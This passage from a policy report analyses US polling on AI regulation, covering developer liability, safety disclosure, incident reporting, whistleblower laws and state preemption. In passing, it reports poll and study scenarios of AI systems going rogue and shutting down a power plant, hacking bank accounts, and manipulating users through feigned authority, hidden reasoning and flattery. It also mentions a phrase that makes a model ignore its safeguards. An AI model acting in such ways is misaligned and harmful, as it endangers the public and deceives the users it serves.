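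People also compare the government with the companies. Millman, writing about the University of Southern California's October survey, reports that distrust of Big Tech crosses party lines. A voter who thinks regulators are mediocre and AI companies are worse could sensibly choose the regulators. This fits the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice result and the Navigator ranking, but not Fathom's survey, where more people trusted tech companies than federal agencies.

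Much of the support may also be shallow. Agreeing to a new agency in a survey is easy, and a short description gives people little reason to think about who would run it. Opponents of a real bill would draw attention to that, perhaps by pointing out that the president would choose the director or that half the senior staff used to work at OpenAI. People who already think Washington is corrupt might find such arguments persuasive. A pollster could test this by asking the same people whether they want an agency, whether they expect it to do its job well and what would change their minds.

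### What a poll on an actual agency would need to ask

The agency that 80% of Americans supported could be strong or weak. It could monitor AI programs, define best practices and make recommendations without the power to compel companies to do anything. Only its last task, enforcing regulation, is clearly binding, and the description doesn't say who would write the regulations. A better poll would ask separately whether the agency should be able to write binding rules, inspect developers' models, fine developers and stop releases. Verasight's June results suggest that fewer people would support the agency if it could stop a release.

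The poll would also need to specify a budget and who would pay. A regulator that could examine every frontier model would need much more than the federal testing center's $15 million. Proposing $500 million a year from taxpayers would probably turn some people against the agency. Fees on developers might be more popular, but they would make the regulator depend on money from the companies it supervises, a common criticism of the fees drug companies pay for product reviews. Respondents should hear about that drawback too.

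Independence needs the most explanation, because people may want the agency to be independent of the president, the companies or both. The poll could ask whether the president should be able to dismiss the agency's head without cause, and whether senior staff should have to wait two years before taking a job at an AI company. It should also explain "bipartisan". The word could mean a commission with seats for both parties, which might deadlock, or an agency that both parties voted to create.

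Polls should also let respondents say they would prefer to give these powers to an existing body. Many supporters of a new agency might be just as happy with a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If respondents can only support or oppose a new agency, pollsters can't distinguish these people from those who think the existing offices are unfit for the job.

One question can't include all of this detail, but a pollster could give 1,000 randomly chosen people the short description and another 1,000 the same description with a budget, a funding source and a rule for appointing the head. If support were near 70%, a difference between the groups of more than about four points would be unlikely to come from chance, before accounting for weighting. Giving other groups only one of the added details each would show whether the cost or the president's control over the agency had reduced support.

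## Holding developers liable for harm

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, but the money usually goes to the government. People who want compensation for harm from an AI system normally have to settle with the company or sue it, and neither requires a new agency. Lawmakers can make these lawsuits easier or harder to win by changing whom victims can sue and what they have to prove.

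### Who pays, and on what basis

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and a nurse following its advice gives a patient a dangerous dose. The patient could try to sue the nurse (the user), the clinic (the deploying business) or OpenAI (the developer).

In a negligence case, the patient has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model's medical answers as carefully as a reasonable developer would. Under strict liability, that care would be no defence, but the patient would still have to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm.

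Strict liability and negligence can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts adopted strict liability for products because victims struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless. For faulty designs and missing warnings, the courts have since moved back towards negligence, so a victim may have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A chatbot's bad advice looks more like a faulty design than a manufacturing defect, such as a single contaminated bottle. A "strict" AI law could therefore lead to long arguments about what the developer should have done.

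No American state has a strict liability law for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The European Union has one that covers products released from 9 December 2026. An Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, would treat chatbots as products and let courts hold their providers strictly liable. It follows a section of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which testified for H.B. 5044 in May (EPIC, 2026).

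The law also needs a rule for dividing damages when several parties are at fault. Suppose a jury values the patient's injury at $100,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the clinic and 40% on OpenAI, but the clinic is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the patient gets only OpenAI's $40,000 share. Joint and several liability would let the patient collect the whole $100,000 from OpenAI. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 uses the proportionate approach in some discrimination cases, dividing fault between an AI system's developer and the business that deployed it.

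Damages compensate victims and normally depend on how much harm they suffered, while fines punish the company. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that either one gives companies a financial reason to find risks before release. Calvert's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) reports that families who blamed Character.AI chatbots for their children's suicides sued the company, its two co-founders and Google, and were close to settling in early 2026. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first such lawsuit led by a state.

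### The Institute for Family Studies survey

The most detailed poll on liability comes from the Institute for Family Studies. Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January. They combined a national sample with larger samples in five Republican-leaning states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and in Michigan, which is competitive. They chose states with important upcoming elections or with substantial AI rules already in force. They don't name the polling company, give the field dates or print the full questions.

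About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Support was strong among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters, and was similar or slightly higher in the six states surveyed.

Toscano and Stone then described five cases and asked whether the company should pay. The table gives the national results. Its last two columns are inferences from the short descriptions of the cases.

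| What the AI system does | Support for penalties | Harm at stake | The user's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% | A child's death | Vulnerable |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% | Possibly many deaths | Intends the harm |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% | Danger to many people | None mentioned |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% | Money or liberty | Could have checked |
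| Gives a student wrong study help | 43% | A worse mark | Could have checked |

The one-point differences among the top three cases are not meaningful, but the 11-point drop to the legal error case is too large to be chance, even in a sample of 500. Only the top three have supermajority support.

Toscano and Stone describe these results as support for holding companies "liable", but the wording in their chart is "major financial fines or penalties". Someone who thinks a student should get a refund for bad tutoring might still oppose a major fine. The 43% may therefore underestimate how many people want some compensation in minor cases. It also doesn't show how many people would let the student sue.

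The same ambiguity may help explain why about 80% supported liability for harm to children in general but 70% supported penalties over a teenager's suicide. At least one in ten people must have supported the first but not the second, although a teenager's suicide is among the most serious harms to a child. Some may have wanted damages for the family but not a large fine. Others may have supported the general principle but, when faced with a particular death, considered whether the parents, the school or the illness had also played a part.

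The 43% is also surprisingly high. A textbook publisher doesn't pay a major fine for a wrong answer, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give many wrong answers every day. Some respondents may have been expressing dislike of AI companies, since 71% of voters in the survey saw AI as concerning or a big threat. If so, that dislike also explains part of the support in the other four cases, and the differences between cases are more informative than the absolute levels.

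Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and they cite complaints from respondents that the survey favoured the AI industry. Those complaints came from people angry enough to comment, so they are weak evidence of balance. Saying that a system "convinced" a teenager to commit suicide assumes that the system caused the suicide, which a company would dispute in a real trial.

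A survey with softer wording got a similar result. DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises lawyers on trials, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service. It reported in March that two thirds would hold chatbot companies responsible when their systems "play a role in a suicide". The samples and questions differ, but the stronger verb in the other survey doesn't seem to have added much support.

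### Severity, foreseeability and the user's part

Severity is the simplest explanation for the order of the five cases. The three with the most support involve death or danger to many people, while bad study help may make a student lose a few marks. But severity doesn't explain everything. A terrorist could kill hundreds of people, yet support for holding the developer liable was no higher in that case than in the case of one teenager's suicide. Perhaps people stop distinguishing between harms once they are bad enough, or perhaps they blame the developer less because the terrorist is also guilty.

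Foreseeability could also affect support for liability. Developers have known for years that depressed teenagers talk to chatbots and that terrorists might seek help with weapons, so people may think developers should have prepared. But developers also know that their models make mistakes in legal and school work, so by this reasoning support in those cases should be higher than the survey found. People may instead think of foreseeability as a duty to guard against the worst outcomes.

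A third possible explanation is that the company gets more leniency when the user shares the blame. A lawyer can check a citation and a student can open a textbook, but a depressed teenager is in a poor position to question a chatbot, and the rogue system at the power plant had no user. The terrorist case doesn't fit this explanation, because he is more to blame than any other user on the list and the company still got no leniency.

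The survey can't separate these explanations because its cases differ in several ways at once. A better test would keep the legal error the same and vary one feature at a time. For example, some respondents could read that the error cost a client $500 and others that it sent him to prison for ten years. In another version, respondents could read that the developer had warned lawyers to check every citation.

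Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran experiments closer to this design in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In one, 159 British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated how much blame each party deserved, separately, from 0 to 100. Some read that a malicious user had ordered the hack, and others that the user had only asked the system to "generate money quickly" and left it unsupervised while he went shopping.

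| Party | Average blame, malicious user | Average blame, careless user |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |
| AI system | 49 | 68 |

People blamed the user less than half as much when he meant no harm, but they blamed the developer about as much either way. Apparently, people don't divide a fixed amount of blame between the user and the developer. This fits the terrorist result.

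But the developer was at fault in both versions of the experiment. When the user was malicious, the developer had discovered before release that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. When the user was careless, the developer had failed to test the system properly. Knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse than skipping tests, so the extra blame for doing so may have hidden a reduction in blame due to the user's malice. The experiment also doesn't show what people think of a developer that tested well and still failed to prevent the harm, which is the case where the choice between negligence and strict liability matters most.

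People also blamed the user less when the story included a careless developer. The user's average blame was 36 in that case, compared with 50 in an earlier experiment with a similar innocent request but no mention of the developer. Who appears in a poll question can therefore affect the answer. Toscano and Stone asked only whether the company should pay, so their respondents didn't have to weigh the company's responsibility against anyone else's.

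### When people blame the machine

Some people blame the AI system itself, which can't pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Among those who passed the attention checks for both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the system in at least one case.

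The researchers then explained that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the new division, this person raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

That participant was unusual in cutting the company's share, but in 73% of the answers that had blamed the system, some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this happened because the remaining shares all grew in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 27% of the answers. A poll respondent who says "the AI" was responsible for a death may therefore not want its maker to pay all the damages.

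Jurors could also put much of the blame on victims. In the weight-loss case, a man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had got from a chatbot, although the chatbot had recommended seeing a doctor. Participants gave the victim 64% of the fault on average after the researchers ruled out blaming the system. If a jury reached that figure in a state that bars claims from victims who are at least half at fault, he would get nothing.

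Whom people blame also depends on how the chatbot behaves. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a small study of manipulative chatbot designs. When a chatbot pretended to have authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot hid its reasoning, slightly more people blamed the model (13) than the company (11). When a chatbot flattered the user excessively, six people blamed the user, and one of them complained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

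General alarm about AI may have little influence on whom people hold responsible for its harms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms. Ninety-seven of them read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. The articles made them more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety tests, but the evidence favoured little or no change in how they ranked users and companies. However, a ranking can't show whether people wanted the company to pay more, because a company already ranked first can't move higher.

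Participants in these experiments were not asked to divide blame between a developer and a separate business that deployed its model. In the clinic example, the results offer some evidence on how people would compare the nurse's blame with a company's, but almost none on how they would compare the clinic's with OpenAI's.

### Chatbot bills and the right to sue

State lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots. American legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). In April, *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported that 25 states were considering bills to expose AI companies to civil suits for failing to protect chatbot users, and that three had already enacted protections.

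Support for a right to sue looks strongest when the victim is a child. In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies surveyed 2,000 people and found that nine supported letting families sue AI companies whose products harm a child for every one who opposed it. That ratio could mean 90% support and 10% opposition, or 72% and 8% with a fifth unsure.

A poll from the same month that asked about victims of any age found less support. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 62% of the registered voters surveyed thought people harmed by "false, misleading or illegal recommendations" from AI should be able to hold the companies liable for damages. The polling company Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults online from 6 to 11 September, including 1,700 registered voters, for whom the margin of error was 2.4 points. On another question, 18%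 of the voters were unsure, so many of the 38% who didn't express support for liability may have been undecided rather than opposed.

This question is clearer than most because it specifies damages for the person harmed. But it combines a false recommendation, such as a wrong museum opening time, with an illegal one, such as advice to evade taxes. It also doesn't specify whether the company must have been careless to be liable. An older AI Policy Institute poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, is even less specific. It found that 73% thought AI companies should be liable for harm from technology they create, which supporters of either negligence or strict liability could agree with.

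In the DOAR survey, older people were more likely than younger people to hold chatbot companies responsible for suicides, and people who used AI regularly or knew it well were less likely to. Support for liability could therefore weaken as more people use chatbots. But regular users may have been more favourable to AI before they began using it, in which case wider use wouldn't change many minds.

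### Limits on liability and the Illinois bill

Companies have also sought protection from lawsuits. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", but only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Developers would also have had to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026).

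A reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one may fail to notice a risk it should have found. Because SB 3444 used the word "recklessly", a developer that published its reports but carelessly missed a flaw could have escaped liability for a catastrophe.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026 but distanced itself from the bill's liability shield a month later. It told the state senate in testimony, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026).

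The only poll figure in this dispute came from Scott Wisor, an opponent of the shield and policy director of the Secure AI Project. He said his group had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and 90% opposed an exemption. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reprints his statement, which gives no sample size, dates or exact wording. As he described it, the question was about a plain exemption, whereas SB 3444 would have kept liability for intentional and reckless harm and protected only companies that published reports. Many of the 90% might have opposed that too, but the figure doesn't show how many.

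Polling on federal proposals shows a similar mismatch. The National Parents Union presents the results of its *NPU Poll* (2026) as a rebuke to H.R. 7757, a bill in Congress that the group calls a "legal shield" for the industry. The poll's headline figure is that eight in ten parents want Congress to pass meaningful child protections, but a parent could want those without having a view on who should be able to sue.

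Deciding whether following safety rules should protect a company in court is harder than deciding whether to exempt it from liability. The argument for protection is that developers that pass demanding tests deserve some certainty, and that giving it to them would encourage others to do the same. One objection is that rules go out of date, and victims would go uncompensated for harms the rules failed to cover. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company was careful, but not as conclusive proof, so a carmaker that passes every required crash test can still lose a lawsuit over a faulty fuel tank.

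Public support for protecting developers from liability probably depends on what they must do in return. SB 3444 required little more than published reports. People who would reject those terms might accept protection for developers that pass government tests and annual independent audits, particularly if victims could still recover their medical costs. Neither the 90% figure nor the surveys by Toscano and Stone, DOAR and Demand Progress measure support for protection on these stricter terms.

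### Could liability make AI less useful?

Critics of chatbot liability worry that it would hurt people whom chatbots help. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that if companies can be sued over any conversation later linked to a suicide, they will make chatbots recite a crisis line number or end the conversation at the slightest hint of distress. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* makes the same prediction about California's chatbot law. A lonely person who would never call a crisis line might then lose the only conversation he was willing to have. His family would find it hard to sue over help he never received, so companies would have a stronger incentive to avoid harmful conversations than to provide helpful ones.

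The public seems to support some of the responses these critics fear. In the DOAR survey, more than three quarters of respondents supported safeguards such as providing hotline information, refusing to discuss suicide methods or passing worrying conversations to human reviewers. But people who support providing a hotline number may not want the chatbot to stop talking. DOAR's published summary mentions no question that told people a cautious chatbot might help fewer users.

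A developer that releases an open model by publishing its weights can't withdraw it or watch how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. If courts made the developer pay for harm those users caused, it might stop publishing weights, and researchers and small companies would lose free access to good models. The counterargument is that a developer who can't control a dangerous model after release has more reason to be careful beforehand.

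In the AI Policy Institute's older liability poll, 65% thought keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors was more important than providing its benefits to everyone. This suggests that many voters would accept less open access for more safety, but the question didn't mention open models or lawsuits. The jointly written 2024 question about SB 1047 did include a warning about open-source AI, and 62% still supported the bill. However, people may have accepted the bill's liability for catastrophic harm to get its safety tests.

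Californian voters who worked in tech favoured SB1047 by 64% to 17%, a slightly larger margin than among all voters in the state, according to the AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*.

Joint and several liability is riskiest for small developers. A startup that was 10% at fault for a $50 million loss could owe all of it if the other defendants had no money. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour this rule for careless companies and users, accept that it could slow innovation by smaller firms, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm outweighs this. Insurance could spread the risk, though insurers may charge a lot to cover a new technology with few past claims. Neither Toscano and Stone nor Demand Progress reports asking people about these effects on small firms, so the majorities they found for liability may include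 people who had not considered them.

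## Safety disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection

People who sue an AI company often have to show what it knew about a danger, but the company holds most of that evidence. Lawmakers can make some of it available sooner by requiring developers to publish safety plans, publish test results or report incidents to an authority, or by protecting employees who raise concerns.

### Who learns what, and when

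A published safety plan describes what a developer intends to do about serious risks, often before anyone knows how a particular model will behave, while published test results show what the developer found when it examined that model. For example, a developer might promise in its plan to test whether the model helps novices make a pathogen, then find that it did in some trials. A company would be much less comfortable publishing that result than the plan.

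An incident report goes to officials after something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that criminals have stolen one of its models and used it to injure people. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have to report this by 4 March. California's 15-day limit would give it until 16 March, but it would have only 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat was imminent (California Legislature, 2025). The public might never hear about it, because both states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

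Whistleblower protection helps officials learn what a company has chosen not to tell them. The state laws differ widely on this protection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, while Illinois requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

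California narrowed its rules before passing them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Companies may therefore not have to report some near misses.

### Polls on the separate duties

The most detailed evidence comes from Massachusetts, where MassINC Polling Group asked voters about nine duties separately in its survey for Anthropic. The table shows five of these duties, with the closest national results.

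| Duty | Poll | Support | Oppose | Unsure or no answer | Did the question include an objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly explain how the company handles major risks | MassINC Polling Group | 86% | 8% | 7% | No |
| Publish safety-test results | Verasight | 89% | 11% | Not offered | No |
| Tell the attorney general about serious problems within 15 days | MassINC Polling Group | 86% | 7% | 7% | No |
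| Report urgent dangers to life within 24 hours | MassINC Polling Group | 91% | 5% | 5% | No |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | MassINC Polling Group | 77% | 11% | 12% | No |
| Protect employees who report problems | MassINC Polling Group | 88% | 6% | 6% | No |
| Protect employees who report problems | AI Policy Institute | 69% | 14% | 17% | Yes |

All seven results are supermajorities, but only the last comes from a question that gave people a reason to say no.

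In Massachusetts, the package that combined several of these duties had 75% support, slightly less than any duty on its own. People who dislike one part of a package may reject all of it. The fines were the least popular part, with nearly the same support as the package. When MassINC Polling Group instead asked about requirements like those in New York and California to publish plans and report incidents, without mentioning fines, 79% were in favour. A poll on a whole bill can understate support for its reporting rules as well as overstate it.

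The proposed rules had strong support in both parties. *How Massachusetts Sees AI* (Koczela, 2026) reports that, on average, 75% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans "strongly" supported the nine duties. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) mistakenly gives 56% as the average support among all respondents. Among all voters, strong support averaged 68%, and support of any strength averaged about 86%.

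### Publishing test results

In Verasight's June survey, 89% of respondents also supported requiring AI companies to publish the safety-test results of their most powerful models, including 55% who strongly supported it. Support was nearly the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%).

The difference by age was larger. Verasight found that 63% of people aged 65 and over strongly supported disclosure, compared with 47% of those under 30. But in Massachusetts, average strong support for the nine duties was 66% among voters under 30 and 69% among those aged 60 and over, so older people don't always feel much more strongly about AI rules.

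The 55% also doesn't show that people care less about test results than about safety plans, which 66% strongly supported in Massachusetts, because the two polls offered different answer choices. Verasight's milder answer was "support", while MassINC's was "somewhat support". A person with a firm but not passionate view could choose "support" in Verasight's poll and "strongly support" in MassINC's.

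"Results" could mean a one-page summary or the full record of every test. A summary might state that a model passed its cybersecurity tests without giving enough detail for an outside researcher to check the claim. Some of the 89% may want the full record, while others may only want to know that somebody ran the tests.

### The Utah bill

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), was a disclosure bill in a strongly Republican state. It required certain developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and summaries of their risk assessments. It also covered incident reports and whistleblowers.

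The White House opposed Utah's HB 286 in a letter of 12 February, calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). In response, the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) argued that the bill would be popular with voters, based on answers from more than 500 Utahns in the institute's December 2025 survey.

That survey found that 63% of Utah's Republicans and 68% of its Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI, and that majorities favoured fining companies in four of the five cases of harm described in the previous section. It didn't ask about HB 286 or safety plans. A person could support both state regulation and fines and still think published safety plans are pointless, because fines punish a company after harm occurs, while HB 286 was mainly meant to make companies explain their precautions beforehand.

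According to Deseret News (2026), a January poll by Public Opinion Strategies found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of HB 286, about 80% of them strongly. Two advocacy groups that promoted the bill, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll.

The bill's supporters described one of these results too loosely. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* announces that 90% of voters support the bill, but later states that the 90% supported requiring developers to "implement safety and security protocols" to manage critical risks and protect children. A company could implement such protocols without publishing anything about them. The Deseret News summary is therefore better evidence of support for published plans, as long as the questions described each component fairly.

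In a third survey, the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, polled 1,147 of the state's voters between 27 January and 9 February (Monson, 2026, *Utah & AI*). In every area covered except family life, between 73% and 87% wanted some regulation of AI. But respondents gave parents the most responsibility for children's safety with AI, and the state and federal governments the least. Monson concludes that voters want general guidelines, not intrusive laws.

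The Sutherland Institute's survey had no question about safety plans either, but its results are compatible with support for HB 286. Under the bill, each company would have written its own plan, which is a fairly light form of regulation. The bill still failed, which KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes to federal pressure.

### How little polling there is on incident reporting

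Few polls ask about incident reporting alone. The Massachusetts survey is the clearest example. The Utah poll presumably included it as one of the bill's components. Polls about the two best-known state laws are less useful for measuring support for incident reporting.

*NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reports that 84% of New York voters supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. Shelter's firm, Beacon Research, surveyed 1,002 registered voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025, and the article is sponsored content. It describes the bill as requiring tests for catastrophic risks before release and safeguards if the tests find a serious threat. The description doesn't mention incident reporting, so the 84% figure doesn't measure support for the 72-hour reporting limit. The final law also relies more on developers' own safety frameworks than the description suggests.

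Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 California adults through YouGov between 27 June and 24 July 2025, while SB 53 was pending. It found that Californians thought the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. This supports the idea behind SB 53's safety frameworks, but such a requirement would not necessarily make companies publish their plans or report harm that occurs.

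The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 56% of 866 likely voters in a Republican-held Californian district opposed weakening the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. Some respondents may not have known that one of those laws requires incident reports.

There is little direct evidence on whether the public supports incident reporting, and support can't be reliably inferred from survey questions about "transparency". Transparency can mean labelling AI-generated images, telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot, publishing a safety plan or giving the government details of training data. A voter could want more transparency because they are tired of fake videos and have no view on incident reports.

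Transparency also often appears in survey questions as part of a larger package of measures. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 73% preferred data centers with AI guardrails, while 6% preferred data centers with no AI-specific rules. Transparency was only one of the guardrails listed in the question, so the result does not show that 73% support transparency on its own.

The inference is weakest for confidential reports. A person who wants transparency probably wants to know what AI companies are doing, but under the Californian and New York laws these reports go only to officials. Some supporters of transparency might consider such reports harmful if they let the government and a company conceal a disaster. Others might think officials need the facts more than the public does.

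The Massachusetts questions avoid most of these problems, but they don't show which deadline people prefer. The 15-day question was about "serious AI safety problems", while the 24-hour question was about cases in which people could soon be killed or seriously hurt. The extra support for the 24-hour rule may reflect the greater danger rather than the shorter deadline. The questions also covered problems that had not yet hurt anyone, so they describe a broader reporting duty than California's, which leaves out some near misses.

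Although 86% of voters supported having companies report serious problems to the attorney general, only 33% thought that office should be mainly responsible for enforcing the rules, while 39% preferred a separate state agency or commission. At least 53% therefore supported the reports without choosing the attorney general as the main enforcer.

### Protecting employees who speak up

The AI Policy Institute's question on whistleblowers is the best test of public support for any measure in this section because it included objections. It described the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress that would protect AI company employees from retaliation when they report safety risks or legal violations to the government. The bill would also override non-disclosure agreements that stop employees from speaking out.

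The survey question included opponents' argument that the bill could lead to costly legal disputes and let employees leak proprietary information "under the guise of safety concerns". Even so, 69% supported the bill, 14% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Support was almost the same among Republicans (70%), independents (69%) and Democrats (68%).

The wording may have raised support for the bill in other ways. Respondents were told that the bill was bipartisan and had a sponsor from each party, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, which could have reassured supporters of both parties. They were also told as a fact that non-disclosure agreements currently prevent many AI employees from speaking out, which is an argument for the bill.

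Support for the national bill was 19 points lower than support for the Massachusetts whistleblower rule. Unsure respondents explain only part of this gap. Among people who took a side, 83% supported the national bill and 94% the Massachusetts rule. Party made almost no difference in the national survey, so the larger share of Democrats in Massachusetts probably explains little of the rest. The objections probably account for some of the remaining gap, and the institute's opt-in sample may too.

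Much of this support may reflect general approval of whistleblowers rather than views about AI. The National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites a Marist poll in which 81% of likely voters said stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud should be a priority for Congress.

Both AI questions also describe broader protection than California's law offers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the law covers only employees of frontier companies who report a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported that a model gave dangerous medical advice to a few patients might not qualify, though many poll respondents who supported protection would probably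 expect the law to cover her.

### Is disclosure the easiest measure to support?

There are good reasons to expect public support for these measures. Disclosure seems to cost companies almost nothing, and it doesn't keep any product off the market. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the whistleblower bill imposes no affirmative obligations on companies, which only have to refrain from retaliating. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defends HB 286 on similar grounds, noting that it would create no new agency and no private right to sue. According to the Utah release, most AI companies had also already promised to write safety plans, so a law could seem to require little more than they were already doing.

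Disclosure seems to be more popular than punishment or prohibition, but not more popular than testing. Verasight found the same support for publishing test results as for independent review before deployment (89%), and less for letting the government block a risky system (80%). In the AI Policy Institute's survey, whistleblower protection had no more support than the bill requiring safety tests, which 71% supported. In Massachusetts, 86% supported making companies explain how they handle catastrophic risks, and 85% supported making them check their systems for such risks. Support fell more clearly when a question mentioned fines or blocking a release.

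### The objections that polls leave out

One of companies' three main objections to disclosure rules is that they expose trade secrets. A detailed test report could show competitors how a developer trains its models or which abilities its next product will have. The AI Policy Institute tested a version of this objection in its whistleblower question, but only for leaks by employees. The Verasight and Massachusetts questions on publishing plans and test results didn't include it.

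Security may be a stronger objection. If a developer finds a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards, publishing that phrase before fixing the problem would help attackers. The developer could leave it out, but companies that decide what to omit can also hide embarrassing failures. One solution is to give the full results to officials and a shorter version to the public. California has a similar arrangement, which lets large developers confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Verasight's question did not include such a compromise, which some respondents might have preferred.

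One objection is the paperwork. A company might have to update its plan every year, explain each major change and meet different deadlines in different states. During an emergency, the engineers who understand the problem may have to spend the first day or two writing to officials instead of fixing it. Short deadlines can also lead to inaccurate reports.

The closest evidence on this objection comes from another question in the AI Policy Institute's survey, about requiring developers to protect their systems against foreign governments. Critics warned of "costly compliance requirements", but 70% supported the proposal and 14% opposed it. Voters may, however, be more willing to accept compliance costs for keeping technology from foreign governments than for producing an annual report.

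Supporters of stricter rules worry instead that disclosure achieves too little, because a published plan can be weak. None of the questions in the table covered whether people would accept published plans in place of mandatory tests, and those who support both might be unhappy with a law that required only the plans.

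## Blocking state AI laws

Developers of frontier models must publish safety plans and report incidents only because a few states require it. A federal law that overrode state AI laws could end these requirements, however popular they are. Republican leaders have been trying to pass such a law since 2025, and advocacy groups commissioned polls on several of the attempts as they happened.

### From the moratorium to the Obernolte-Trahan bill

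The House narrowly passed the ten-year moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the moratorium would have overridden all state laws written specifically for AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove it from the bill.

Some of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium may have objected to its length, its place in a budget bill or the lack of federal rules to replace the state laws, but still wanted one national standard to preempt those laws. Voters who tell a pollster they oppose the moratorium may hold the same view.

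By 17 November House Republican leaders were considering a second attempt, this time through the defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members are reluctant to vote it down over one provision they dislike. That month Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The second attempt also failed.

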